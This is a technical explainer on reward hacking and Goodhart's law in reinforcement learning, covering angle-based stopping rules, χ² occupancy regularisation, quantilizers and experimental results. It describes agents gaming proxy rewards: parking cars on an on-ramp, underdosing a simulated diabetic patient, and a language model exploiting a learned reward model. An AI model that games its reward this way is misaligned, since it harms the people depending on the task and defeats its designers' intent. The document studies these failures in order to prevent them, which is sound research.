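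The experiments apply optimisation pressure in two ways. One adds a bonus to the proxy for choosing actions randomly and gradually shrinks that bonus. The other chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the best proxy return available after it, and gradually sharpens that preference. Both start near the uniform policy and end at the proxy's optimum. Both compute each policy by dynamic programming, so the results contain no noise from learning. In the triangle, the two methods give the same curve, which cuts the corner at the turn, so true return peaks at about 0.48 instead of 0.556 before falling to 0.2.

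Of 30,400 data points, 19.3% showed a drop, meaning that true return ended below its peak. The data points are not all independent, because each pair of rewards appears twice, once for each method, and ten proxies share each true reward. The percentage also depends on how the rewards were blended, and nobody knows how that blending compares with the mistakes real designers make. The result shows that drops are easy to find without searching for them, but it doesn't estimate how often a deployed agent would show one.

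Follow-up runs varied one feature at a time. Larger angles went with larger drops (a correlation of 0.29) and earlier peaks, as expected from the geometry. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards (a higher γ) had slightly larger drops. The number of states made no detectable difference. Most drops were small. At γ = 0.9, the average drop estimated from the fitted line was about 1% of the gap between the best and worst possible true returns, counting cases without a drop as zero.

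Li and colleagues found the same rise and fall in true reward under two other training rules. In the full version of their one-step problem, a third action earns nothing, and the brevity and correctness actions each have a 10% chance of earning both points. The correctness action usually earns its own point. The true reward weights correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, which puts it at an angle of about 52° to the summed proxy. They started with a 45% chance of the correctness action and a 5% chance of the brevity action. They computed the average course of training under GRPO, an algorithm widely used on language models, and under exact policy gradient, which follows the slope of return with respect to the policy's own parameters. Under both, the correctness action first became more likely, then the brevity action replaced it entirely, and true reward rose and fell with the correctness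 action's probability. Neither rule is steepest ascent in Ω, so the rise and fall doesn't depend on following that exact path.

### When to stop

If a designer knows that the angle is at most θ, the same geometry says when continuing becomes dangerous. Consider a step at angle α to r_1. Among all rewards within θ of the proxy, the one that does worst from this step makes an angle of α + θ with it. Its return falls if α + θ is more than 90°, which is the same as cos α < sin θ. Since proxy return rises at a rate of ‖r_1‖ cos α, the designer can check this from the proxy alone. The rule is to stop before the first step from π_i to π_{i+1} for which

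(J_1(π_{i+1}) − J_1(π_i)) / ‖μ_{i+1} − μ_i‖ < sin θ ‖r_1‖,

where J_1 is proxy return and μ_i is the occupancy measure of π_i. The factor (1−γ) appears in both the numerator and the denominator on the left, so it makes no difference whether the occupancy measure is normalised.

In the triangle, the threshold is 0.866 × 0.748 = 0.648. Proxy return rises by 0.748 per unit of distance on the first leg, which is above the threshold, but by only 0.141 on the second, which is below it. The rule therefore stops optimisation at the turn, where true return is 0.556. It would have allowed the second leg only if the designer had been sure that the angle was below 11°.

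The inequality in Karwowski and colleagues' pseudocode is reversed. An optimiser that followed it would stay at the uniform policy instead of taking the first leg of the triangle. They state the rule correctly in their formal result, and add that if the gain per unit of distance never increases, the stopping point has the best worst-case true return of any policy on the path, where the worst case is over all rewards of a fixed length within θ of the proxy. If the gain per unit of distance sometimes increases, the optimiser may stop too soon, but true return still never falls.

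### What stopping costs

The rule doesn't distinguish harmful turns from harmless ones. Suppose the true reward in the triangle were (0.2, 0, 1). This reward is also at 60° to the proxy, and its return also rises from 0.4 to 0.556 on the first leg, but on the second leg its return rises to 1. Nothing before the turn distinguishes this reward from the original one, so a designer who knows only the angle has to give up either the guarantee or the possible gain. If the true reward's direction were equally likely to be anywhere within 60° of the proxy's, the second leg would lower the true return 41% of the time.

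Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in the same environments, using the actual angle between each pair of rewards. The rule eliminated every drop but lost a lot of true reward. The table gives the average and median percentage lost, with a range where the two ways of applying pressure gave different results.

| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 42–44% |
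| Grid with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Grid with random rewards | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Tree | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Random MDP | 10% | 0.1% |

In random MDPs the rule usually loses almost no reward, though a few large losses raise the average loss. In the cliff environment it typically loses more than two fifths of the reward. Losses are smaller when the angle is small.

Even when there was a drop to prevent, stopping often lost more true return than it saved. A line fitted to those cases puts the break-even point at a drop of about 21% of the gap between the best and worst possible true returns. Individual cases scatter widely around the line, but most drops were far smaller than the break-even point. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule for when avoiding a drop is essential, and these results support that restriction.

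They also give an upper bound on how far the final policy falls short of the true optimum. The proof assumes the whole path runs straight along r_1, so the bound can fail after the path turns. At the third corner of the triangle, the bound is 0.75 but the actual shortfall is 0.8.

### Optimising for the worst case

Instead of using the stopping rule to pick a point on one path, a designer could search all of Ω for the policy with the best worst-case return over every reward within θ of the proxy. Shaping can shift a reward's returns by any constant, so the returns need a common zero before they can be compared. Projecting the rewards provides one, and in the triangle it gives the uniform policy a return of zero under every reward.

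For θ below 90°, Karwowski and colleagues show that the worst-case problem is equivalent to maximising

J_1(π) − tan θ ‖r_1‖ ‖μ_⊥‖,

where μ_⊥ is the part of the projected occupancy measure at right angles to r_1. Movement along r_1 is free, and sideways movement costs more the less the designer trusts the proxy. The worst case is a minimum of linear functions of μ, so the quantity being maximised is concave and has no false peaks. In the triangle its maximum is at the turn, (0, 0.444, 0.556), so here no policy anywhere in Ω has a better worst case than the one the stopping rule finds. Their experiments cover only the stopping rule.

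Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) solve a closely related problem in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*. They assume that the true reward table is within a distance δ of the proxy's, rather than within an angle. In the worst case, the true reward falls furthest below the proxy at the state-action pairs the agent visits most. For Euclidean distance, the worst-case return is J_1(π) − δ‖μ_π‖, and the penalty δ‖μ_π‖ is smallest when the agent spreads its time evenly across state-action pairs. With δ set to 0.825, the distance between the two rewards in the triangle, the policy with the best worst-case return is (0, 0.41, 0.59), which is close to the turn and has a true return of 0.53.

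Gadot and colleagues also give a policy-gradient method and prove that it converges. The drawback is that their uncertainty set uses the ordinary distance between rewards, which, unlike the angle, changes with shaping and scale.

### Where would the angle come from?

The stopping rule depends on a reliable upper limit on θ. If the limit is too low, the rule may give no protection, and if it is too high, the rule stops too early. In the experiments the limit was exact because the researchers had both the proxy and the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or from expert judgements of the true reward. Measuring distances in Ω also takes a lot of computation in large environments, because it requires estimating occupancy measures from sampled runs.

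In reply to Karwowski and colleagues' LessWrong summary of the paper, John Wentworth objected that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. One of his examples is the story of British officials who paid for dead snakes and got snake farms. The bounty was a reasonable measure until people began farming snakes, after which it measured nothing the officials wanted. The triangle has the same structure. Action 2 scores much higher than action 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, and the problem comes entirely from action 3. A designer who had seen only the first two actions would have no reason to suspect an angle of 60°.

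One of the paper's authors largely accepted this objection. The angle gives every state-action pair equal weight, however rarely the agent visits it, so two rewards can agree closely on the agent's present behaviour and still have a large angle between them. The theorem still holds, but the designer can't get θ by checking how well the proxy has worked so far. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a quantity that is easier to estimate. It trains against the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy under a reference policy, so the pairs that this policy visits often count for more.

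Other commenters questioned how useful the rule would be in practice. One imagined an agent that plays Mario and earns points for moving right. Early training makes the agent more likely to fall into the first pit, so it also increases a hypothetical reward for falling into pits, which drops once the agent learns to jump. A rule that protects every reward that training initially improves would have to stop training before the first jump. Another commenter replied that a tight limit on the angle excludes such perverse rewards. This is right, but the rule then again depends entirely on knowing θ. A third pointed out that the rule tends to stop at policies that still randomise, and that a good expected return doesn't prevent bad individual runs. At the turn in the triangle, for example, the agent still takes action 3 more than half the time, although that action's true reward is only 0.2.

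Designers may do better to learn more about the true reward at the stopping point. At the turn in the triangle, they need to find out only whether action 2 has a higher true reward than action 3. Karwowski and colleagues sketch an algorithm that gets a better proxy and a tighter angle whenever the rule would stop, and then continues. They prove that it reaches the true optimum, on the strong assumption that this information becomes arbitrarily accurate, but they did not test the algorithm.

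Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, estimate how much further extra data lets an optimiser move from its starting policy. They measure this distance by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The proxies they study are learned from M comparisons between pairs of answers. In their model, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of either the permitted divergence or log M, whichever is smaller. The formula fitted well in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, in which a language model with 70 billion parameters served as the true reward. It implies that the permitted divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons justify adding about 2.3 to it, however large it already is.

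## Does staying close to a trusted policy's occupancy measure prevent reward hacking?

A designer who knew the angle between the proxy and the true reward could tell when to stop optimising, but nobody can measure that angle from an agent's past behaviour. Designers often do have a policy they already trust, such as ordinary human driving or an existing controller. *Correlated Proxies* uses this base policy to define reward hacking and to derive a penalty against it, which grows as the agent's occupancy measure moves away from the base policy's. If a policy's proxy gain exceeds the penalty, its true return is higher than the base policy's.

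### Proxies that look right under the base policy

A designer of traffic-control software might reward average speed, because when humans drive, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. An agent that optimises this reward can learn to park its cars on a highway on-ramp, which keeps traffic on the highway moving fast, but the drivers behind the parked cars never arrive. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so their behaviour did not reveal the problem.

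To make this precise, let b be the base policy and μ_b its occupancy measure. Write R_0 and J_0 for the true reward and return, and R_1 and J_1 for the proxy's. Let σ_0 and σ_1 be the standard deviations of the two rewards over the state-action pairs that b visits, weighted by μ_b. The standardised rewards

Z_0 = (R_0 − J_0(b))/σ_0 and Z_1 = (R_1 − J_1(b))/σ_1

have mean 0 and variance 1 under μ_b. The proxy is r-correlated if Σ μ_b Z_0 Z_1 = r for some r above 0. Reward hacking then means that a policy optimised for an r-correlated proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

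In the triangle example from the previous section, a uniform base policy gives r = 0.5, the cosine of the 60° angle between the rewards. On the second leg, true return stays above the base policy's 0.4 until action 3's share reaches 0.75, so the losses before that point are not reward hacking under this definition.

The value of r depends heavily on the base policy. If the base policy splits its time between actions 2 and 3, then r = −1 and the proxy doesn't qualify. If the base policy almost never takes action 3, r is close to 1, because the rewards broadly agree about the other two actions.

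### A lower bound on the true gain

Measure gains over the base policy in standard deviations, so that

G_0 = (J_0(π) − J_0(b))/σ_0 and G_1 = (J_1(π) − J_1(b))/σ_1.

The χ² divergence between the two occupancy measures is

χ² = Σ (μ_π − μ_b)²/μ_b.

The main theorem in *Correlated Proxies* is that, for any policy π that visits only state-action pairs the base policy also visits,

G_0 ≥ (G_1 − √(1−r²) √χ²) / r.

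The proof takes a few lines. Return is linear in the occupancy measure, so

G_1 − rG_0 = Σ (μ_π − μ_b)(Z_1 − rZ_0).

Multiplying and dividing each term by √μ_b turns the sum into the dot product of two vectors, one with entries √μ_b (Z_1 − rZ_0) and the other with entries (μ_π − μ_b)/√μ_b. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this dot product is at most the product of the vectors' lengths. The second vector has length √χ². The squared length of the first is the average of (Z_1 − rZ_0)² under μ_b, which is 1 − 2r·r + r² = 1 − r². Therefore G_1 − rG_0 ≤ √(1−r²) √χ², and rearranging gives the theorem.

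To raise the bound, the designer maximises J_1(π) − λ√χ², where λ = σ_1√(1−r²). Everything in this objective except r comes from the proxy and the two policies. If the proxy is perfectly correlated with the true reward (r = 1), λ is zero and there is no penalty.

A worse proxy does not give a better guarantee, even though the bound divides by r. The same Cauchy–Schwarz argument shows that G_1 is at most √χ², so the bound is at most √χ² times (1 − √(1−r²))/r, a factor that rises from about r/2 for small r to 1 at r = 1. *Correlated Proxies* describes the bound as decreasing in r, but this cap implies the opposite.

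### The exact worst case

The bound is valid but usually too pessimistic. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* derives the exact worst-case true gain using Lagrange multipliers. The same result follows from the geometry of two unit vectors at a fixed angle.

We can treat functions of state-action pairs as vectors, with the inner product of f and g defined as the average of f·g under μ_b. The standardised rewards Z_0 and Z_1 are then unit vectors, and the angle φ between them satisfies cos φ = r. If L = μ_π/μ_b is the density ratio, the vector L − 1 has length √χ², and its inner products with Z_0 and Z_1 are the gains G_0 and G_1.

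Split both L − 1 and Z_0 into a part along Z_1 and a part at right angles to it. The part of L − 1 along Z_1 has length G_1, so by Pythagoras the other part has length √(χ² − G_1²). Likewise, Z_0 has a part of length r along Z_1 and a part of length √(1−r²) at right angles. The designer knows nothing about the direction of this last part, and in the worst case it points directly against the policy's sideways movement. The smallest possible true gain is therefore

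rG_1 − √(1−r²) √(χ² − G_1²).

This objective has the same form as Karwowski and colleagues' worst-case objective, except that the weight on each state-action pair depends on how often the base policy visits it. In the triangle, where the base policy is uniform, the two objectives have the same optimal policy.

| Policy | Proxy gain G_1 | √χ² | First bound | Exact worst case | Actual gain G_0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
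| Turn | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Corner | 0.93 | 1.41 | −0.60 | −0.46 | −0.46 |

The exact worst case matches the actual gain in both rows because the triangle is so small that only two standardised rewards have a correlation of 0.5 with the proxy, one on each side of it. The two rewards give the same gain at the turn, and the true reward gives the lower gain at the corner.

If β is the angle between L − 1 and the proxy Z_1, the exact worst case equals √χ² cos(φ+β), and the first bound equals √χ² (cos β − sin φ)/cos φ. Both are positive exactly when φ + β is less than 90°. The two bounds therefore guarantee that the same policies beat the base policy, and the exact formula only gives a better estimate of the margin.

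That estimate can still change which policy looks best. In the triangle, maximising the exact worst case gives the turn, where true return is 0.556, while maximising the first bound gives a point slightly past it, (0, 0.435, 0.565), where true return is 0.548.

### Why small changes in action probabilities are not enough

Many training methods use a simpler penalty called action-distribution regularisation. In each state the agent visits, they measure how far its action probabilities have moved from the base policy's, then average these differences over the agent's discounted time. This penalty is easy to compute, and it coincides with occupancy regularisation when each episode consists of a single decision, as in the usual account of training language models. In longer tasks, it can miss most of the change in the occupancy measure.

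Suppose the base policy in the vase world breaks the vase with probability 0.01 per trip, and a new policy breaks it with probability 0.1. The share of time that the vase is broken then rises from 8% to 47%.

| Divergence of the new policy from the base policy | Over action probabilities | Over occupancy measures |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| χ² | 0.43 | 2.27 |

The action penalty is small for two reasons. The robot makes a choice only while the vase is intact, so the time it spends with a broken vase adds nothing to the average. The penalty also compares the chances of breaking the vase on a single trip, while the damage accumulates over all trips.

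The gap widens as the discount factor γ approaches 1. If the base policy breaks the vase with probability 1−γ per trip and the new policy doubles that probability, the share of time with a broken vase rises from about a half to about two thirds, however close γ is to 1. At γ = 0.99, the KL divergence is 0.0013 over action probabilities and 0.058 over occupancy measures. At γ = 0.999, the first falls to 0.00013, but the second is still 0.057.

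*Correlated Proxies* proves that penalising divergence from the base policy's action probabilities cannot guarantee that reward hacking is prevented. The theorem covers any penalty that increases with the average f-divergence, such as KL or χ², between the two policies' action probabilities. For every such penalty and every r below 1, there is an environment with an r-correlated proxy in which some policy does better than the base policy on the penalised proxy but has a lower true return.

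The environment in the proof resembles the vase world. The agent can move from one state to another but can't return. The base policy makes this move with probability 1−γ, and the new policy doubles that probability. The proxy rewards the move and the true reward penalises it. Two other states, which the agent can neither enter nor leave after the start, have the same reward under both functions and are included only to make the overall correlation equal r. As γ approaches 1, the new policy's proxy return rises by about (1−r)/6 and its true return falls by the same amount, while the penalty for deviating from the base policy approaches zero.

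By the theorem, any penalty on action probabilities that is fixed in advance fails in some environment. But in a single known, finite environment where the base policy visits every state-action pair, a strong enough penalty of this kind can also work, because a change in action probabilities shifts the occupancy measure by at most a fixed multiple of its size. That multiple grows like 1/(1−γ) and also depends on how rarely the base policy visits its least-visited pair. The occupancy penalty is more practical in that λ depends only on r and the spread of the proxy reward, whatever the environment's dynamics.

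### What large density ratios cost

The theorem also explains why the penalty uses χ² and not the more familiar KL divergence. In terms of the density ratio L,

KL = Σ μ_π log L and χ² = Σ μ_π (L − 1).

KL and χ² divergence are both averages over the new policy's time, but χ² penalizes time spent where the base policy rarely goes much more heavily. Where the new policy spends twice as much time as the base policy, the KL penalty is 0.69 per unit of time and the χ² penalty is 1. Where it spends a hundred times as much, the penalties are 4.6 and 99.

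*Correlated Proxies* compares KL and χ² divergence using d = log L. Up to constants that the paper leaves out, KL divergence is the average of d + e^(−d) − 1, and χ² divergence is the average of e^d + e^(−d) − 2. Both expressions are zero when the policies spend equal time at a state-action pair. For large d, the first grows in proportion to d and the second grows exponentially.

χ² divergence is right to penalize visits to rare state-action pairs heavily, because the correlation between the proxy and the true reward barely constrains the true reward there. Suppose the base policy spends one millionth of its time at some state-action pair. A true reward with a standard deviation of 1 can then be as low as about −870 at that pair and still have a correlation of 0.5 with the proxy. A policy that spends 1% of its time there could lose almost nine standard deviations of true return. Its KL divergence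 from the base policy is only 0.08, but √χ² is 10, which is close to the possible loss.

Making the pair even rarer can give a smaller KL divergence and a larger loss. So if the designer knows only the correlation, no fixed multiple of the KL divergence gives a guarantee, even when the divergence is between occupancy measures. If the designer also knows that true rewards lie within a certain range, a small KL divergence does limit the loss, because it limits how much of its time the agent can spend differently from the trusted policy.

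### Capping the density ratio

An older proposal, the quantilizer, limits the density ratio directly. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, describes it as Jessica Taylor's safer alternative to an agent that always picks the action that looks best. A quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q (the top 10% if q = 0.1) of a base distribution, such as the actions a human might take.

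A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so the expected value of any non-negative cost is at most 1/q times the base distribution's. If human choices cause a disaster once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 that uses them as its base distribution causes one at most once in 100,000. The designer doesn't need to know what the disaster is. Any strategy with this guarantee for every possible cost must have the same cap on each action, and the quantilizer gets the highest expected utility under that cap because it gives the best actions as much probability as the cap allows before moving on to worse ones.

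The cap also limits the χ² divergence to 1/q − 1, but a small χ² divergence still allows a very large density ratio at a pair where the agent spends little time.

The guarantee is most useful for rare, severe harms. It may offer little assurance against ordinary losses, and the choice of q matters. With the uniform base policy in the triangle, q = 2/3 gives actions 2 and 3 equal shares and yields a true return of 0.6. Lowering q to 1/2 raises action 3's share to 2/3, and true return falls to 0.467. At q = 1/3 the quantilizer always takes action 3, and true return is 0.2, half the base policy's. So true return rises and then falls as q shrinks, much as it did along the path of steepest ascent.

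One objection is that an agent looking for a good-enough plan might build a second agent that maximises without limit. If that is a bizarre action under the base distribution, the cap keeps it unlikely. But much depends on that distribution. MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and in cases where ordinary actions often have very high or very low expected utility.

Capping each decision separately causes trouble when decisions repeat, because the allowed increases multiply. If a disaster takes three unusual actions in a row, raising the probability of each tenfold makes the disaster a thousand times as likely. A tenfold cap on the occupancy measure would rule this out, for the same reason that occupancy regularisation catches changes that action-distribution regularisation misses.

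*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization from single actions to whole policies, replacing the unknown cost of an action with an unknown penalty in the reward function. It shows that the resulting optimal policy needs no memory and, under the geometric discounting used throughout these examples, can stay the same over time. It also gives a polynomial-time algorithm that approximates the solution arbitrarily well. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* gives an exact solution by using the flow equations to describe which distributions over states a policy can achieve. In the occupancy polytope, a cap on the density ratio adds one linear inequality, μ(s,a) ≤ μ_b(s,a)/q, for each state-action pair.

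### Good policies that the bound rejects

A positive bound guarantees an improvement, but there may be no policy with a positive bound. For every correlation r between 0 and 1, *Correlated Proxies* constructs an environment in which some policy improves on the base policy under both rewards, but no policy has a positive bound. For every r there is also an environment in which maximising the bound finds the best policy under the true reward, so the correlation alone doesn't determine whether the penalty allows an improvement.

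An agent that handles one request per episode illustrates the first construction with r = 0.5. Two thirds of requests are type A, which allows two responses, and the rest are type B, which allows only one. The base policy picks responses to type A at random, so each of the three request-response pairs occurs in 1/3 of episodes.

| Pair | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Type A, first response | 1 | 1 |
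| Type A, second response | 0 | −1 |
| Type B | −1 | 0 |

Always giving the first response raises proxy return from 0 to 1/3 and true return from 0 to 2/3. The gain in true return is 0.82 standard deviations, but the first bound is −0.60 and the exact worst case is −0.41.

The type B requests lower the correlation because they account for half of the proxy's variance, even though the agent has no influence over them. Potential shaping, which changes rewards without changing how they rank policies, can remove this effect. In a one-step problem, shaping means adding a constant to all rewards for a given type of request. It can turn the proxy column into 0.5, −0.5, 0 and the true column into 1, −1, 0. The correlation is then 1, and the bound equals the actual gain of 0.82. The projected angle of Karwowski and colleagues is 0° with or without this change.

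Shaping can also make a bad proxy correlate positively with the true reward. In the vase world, the proxy ranks all policies in reverse order, and its correlation with the true reward is −0.66 under a base policy that breaks the vase with probability 0.01. Suppose the robot gets an extra reward of 9 for breaking the vase and loses 1 on every later trip. At γ = 0.9 these changes cancel, so the proxy still ranks every pair of policies the wrong way round, but its correlation with the true reward rises to +0.64. The correlation is positive because breaking the vase is a rare event with a high immediate reward under both functions, and the correlation doesn't account for the reward lost in the long run.

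The theorem's guarantee still holds here. With the correct value of r, the penalty outweighs any proxy gain from breaking the vase more often, so the best policy under the penalised proxy is the base policy itself. But the example shows that a fairly high correlation is weak evidence that optimising the proxy will improve the true reward. A designer would do well to remove the parts of both rewards that no policy can influence before relying on r, although this is hard to do for the true reward.

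### All the way or not at all

For a fixed base policy, √χ² is the ordinary distance between μ_π and μ_b, except that changes count for more at state-action pairs the base policy rarely visits. If the agent moves away from μ_b in a straight line through the occupancy polytope, both the proxy gain and √χ² grow in proportion to the distance, so the penalised objective rises or falls at a constant rate along each line. The exact worst case also rises or falls at a constant rate, since √(χ² − G_1²) is the length of the sideways movement.

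Apart from ties, then, the best policy is either the base policy or a point on the boundary of the polytope, where the agent completely stops visiting at least one state-action pair. The designer can't use λ to get a small change from the base policy in a promising direction. In the request example, the threshold for r is √0.75, or about 0.866. A designer who assumes that r is 0.86 gets the base policy, and one who assumes 0.87 gets an agent that always gives the first response.

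A penalty proportional to χ², without the square root, is nearly flat close to the base policy and then grows with the square of the distance, so the optimum moves outwards gradually as the designer weakens the penalty. In the request example, halving the coefficient doubles the optimal policy's distance from the base policy, until the policy reaches the boundary. However, the theorem doesn't supply that coefficient, and the penalty needs the square root to match the worst possible loss.

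### Where the guarantee runs out

The correlation doesn't constrain the true reward at state-action pairs the base policy never visits, so the true reward could be arbitrarily low there. Any policy that visits such a pair has infinite χ² divergence from the base policy. If the base policy is deterministic, the only policy that visits no new pairs is the base policy itself, so no improvement is possible without infinite divergence. Adding some randomness to the base policy allows other behaviour, but the randomness can itself cause damage, as it does in the vase world.

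The designer also has to supply r, which depends on the unknown true reward, and overestimating it weakens the protection. In the triangle the correct value is 0.5. A designer who assumes 0.9 and maximises the first bound gets the policy (0, 0.36, 0.64), whose true return of 0.49 is lower than at the turn but still above the base policy's 0.4. If the designer assumes 0.98, the same method gives the policy at the corner, where the true return is 0.2. Maximising the exact worst case instead keeps the policy at the turn for both values, but that policy also jumps to the corner once the assumed r passes about 0.982 (an angle of 11°).

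For rewards learned from data, the training error gives some information about r. *Correlated Proxies* proves that if the mean squared error under the base policy is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, r is at least 1 − ε. The slightly stronger bound r² ≥ 1 − ε also holds, because the error can't be smaller than the part of the true reward's variance that the proxy leaves unexplained. So a low error on fresh samples from the base policy justifies a small penalty.

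It does not justify dropping the penalty. Suppose the triangle's true reward is still (0, 1, 0.2), but the base policy takes action 3 only once in a thousand times and otherwise chooses evenly between the other two. The learned reward is (0, 1, 1.1), which is wrong only for action 3. Under the base policy, the mean squared error is 0.3% of the variance, and r is 0.998. Without a penalty, the best policy under the learned reward always takes action 3, and true return falls from 0.50 to 0.20.

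A policy that always takes action 3 has a √χ² of about 32, so even with r = 0.998 the bound is −0.60 standard deviations, almost exactly the actual loss. If the policy replaces action 1 with action 2 without changing how often it takes action 3, √χ² is about 1, the bound is 0.94, and the actual gain is 1.00. In this example, a small penalty prevents the harmful change and permits nearly all of the useful one.

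To apply this reasoning, the designer needs training data that represent the base policy, as well as an accurate estimate of the density ratio, which is difficult to get in large environments. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* acknowledges that no principled method exists for choosing the best r, and that the worst-case reward may be so implausible that guarding against it makes the agent too cautious. To address this, it lets the designer assume that the true reward is a weighted sum, with non-negative weights, of known features such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. This assumption rules out many strange rewards and shows which features the policy is most exposed to. The guarantee doesn't cover a true reward that depends on something missing from the list.

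## How well has occupancy regularisation worked in experiments?

A penalty on moving away from the base policy's occupancy measure limits how much true return an agent can lose, but it may also rule out every improvement. Whether it leaves room for improvement depends on the environment. *Correlated Proxies* reports tests in five environments whose proxies are prone to reward hacking. In 2026, one paper tried to improve on the approach and another argued that it often can't work.

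### Five environments, two hacks

| Environment | What the agent controls | Proxy reward | True reward | Base policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Some of the cars near a highway on-ramp | Average speed | Short commutes | Imitates a standard model of human driving |
| Pandemic | The level of lockdown | The true reward without political costs | Few infections, low political and other costs | Imitates real and hand-written government strategies |
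| Glucose | Insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes | Low treatment cost | Low health risk | Imitates a conventional controller |
| Language model | Answers to prompts | A reward model with 70 million parameters | A reward model with 8 billion parameters | A fine-tuned model with 1.4 billion parameters |
| Tomatoes | A watering robot in a small grid | Watered tomatoes, plus a bonus for standing in a sprinkler | Watered tomatoes | Trained on the true reward, then given 10% random actions |

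In all five environments, the proxy correlates positively with the true reward under the base policy, but an agent trained on the proxy alone gets a lower true return than the base policy.

In the traffic hack, described earlier, the agent parks on the on-ramp. The insulin hack is harder to notice because each dose looks reasonable by itself. The agent saves money by giving slightly less insulin than the base policy would, but the shortfalls add up, and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. As in the vase world, small changes in action probabilities produce a large change in the occupancy measure.

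### Results with the best coefficient

The researchers penalised changes either in action probabilities or in the occupancy measure, using KL or χ² divergence. They did five training runs for each of a range of coefficients λ. The table gives the median true return at the best coefficient, with traffic and glucose returns in thousands. "States only" means the penalty ignores which action the agent takes in each state.

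| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| χ², actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| χ², states only | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| χ², states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| KL, states only | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
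| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Occupancy regularisation succeeds most clearly in the glucose environment. The χ² penalty on states and actions closes 86% of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward, while the action penalties leave the patient slightly worse off than the base policy does. In the traffic environment, the χ² penalty on states and actions closes 84% of the gap, but the χ² action penalty also does well, closing 73%. In the tomato environment, the penalised agent outperforms the agent trained on the true reward, so the bottom row isn't an upper limit on performance.

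The pandemic results are much weaker. Every penalty prevents the collapse to −29.57, but the best one closes only 21% of the gap to the agent trained on the true reward. The action penalties barely change the base policy's return.

Penalties on states alone do best in the pandemic environment but are unreliable in traffic. There, the χ² penalty on states alone still lets the agent hack at the coefficient that works best for the χ² penalty on states and actions. A larger coefficient stops the hack, but the agent then does barely better than the base policy. With KL divergence on states alone, the median is good, but the standard deviation across runs is about 23 on a scale where full hacking scores −57, so at least one run must have done very badly.

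For the language model, penalties on actions and on occupancy are the same, so the experiment compares only χ² with KL. The medians are close, but χ² is more reliable. When another language model compared the answers with the base model's, the χ² runs won between 52% and 54% of comparisons. The KL runs won between 12% and 54%, with the low end coming from one run of the five that had hacked the proxy. The "true" reward is itself a learned model, and the researchers didn't train an agent on it because they found that enough optimisation could hack it too.

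### Choosing a coefficient without seeing the true reward

The table overstates how well all the penalties work, because the researchers picked each coefficient by its true return, which a designer can't do. Outside the language model experiment, they tried seven coefficients for each χ² penalty, and the largest was a hundred times the smallest. The next table shows how many of these would have been acceptable, meaning that their median true return beat the base policy's.

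| Environment | χ² on actions | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Pandemic | 0 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Glucose | 0 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Tomatoes | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 |

A designer who picked a coefficient at random from these lists would have improved on the base policy 17 times in 28 with the occupancy penalty and 7 times in 28 with the action penalty. So the advantage of occupancy regularisation doesn't come only from picking the best coefficient afterwards. But the wrong coefficient can be almost as bad as no penalty, as in traffic, where a quarter of the best coefficient gives a return of −54.

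In each of the four environments, the χ² occupancy penalty worked best at λ = 0.2σ_1. The theory's formula, λ = σ_1√(1−r²), gives this value when the correlation r is about 0.98. If the actual correlation is lower, the formula gives a larger penalty than the one that worked best.

The most cautious setting, λ = σ_1, should be safe for any positive correlation. When the penalty applies to states and actions, this setting keeps the agent's return at or above the base policy's in three environments. In glucose, however, the return is −113, far below the base policy's −72.6. An agent that maximised the penalised objective could not score this low, because the base policy was always available to it and the bound would then guarantee at least the base policy's true return. Either training failed to find the optimum, or the neural network that estimates density ratios was inaccurate enough to throw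 training off.

A similar problem may explain some of the action penalty's poor results. A strong enough action penalty should reproduce the base policy, but none of the 21 action-penalty settings in the glucose environment reached the base policy's return.

### Training against the worst case

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* uses the same five environments and the same base policies to compare two training methods. ORPO, the method from *Correlated Proxies*, maximises the simpler lower bound on true return. The newer method maximises the exact worst case over all true rewards with correlation r to the proxy.

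To set r for the newer method, the researchers tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose among them by worst-case return, which a designer can estimate without knowing the true reward. For ORPO they used the recommended settings, which come from a search that used the true reward.

| Environment | Base policy, true return | ORPO, true return | Worst-case method, true return | ORPO, worst case | Worst-case method, worst case |
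|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
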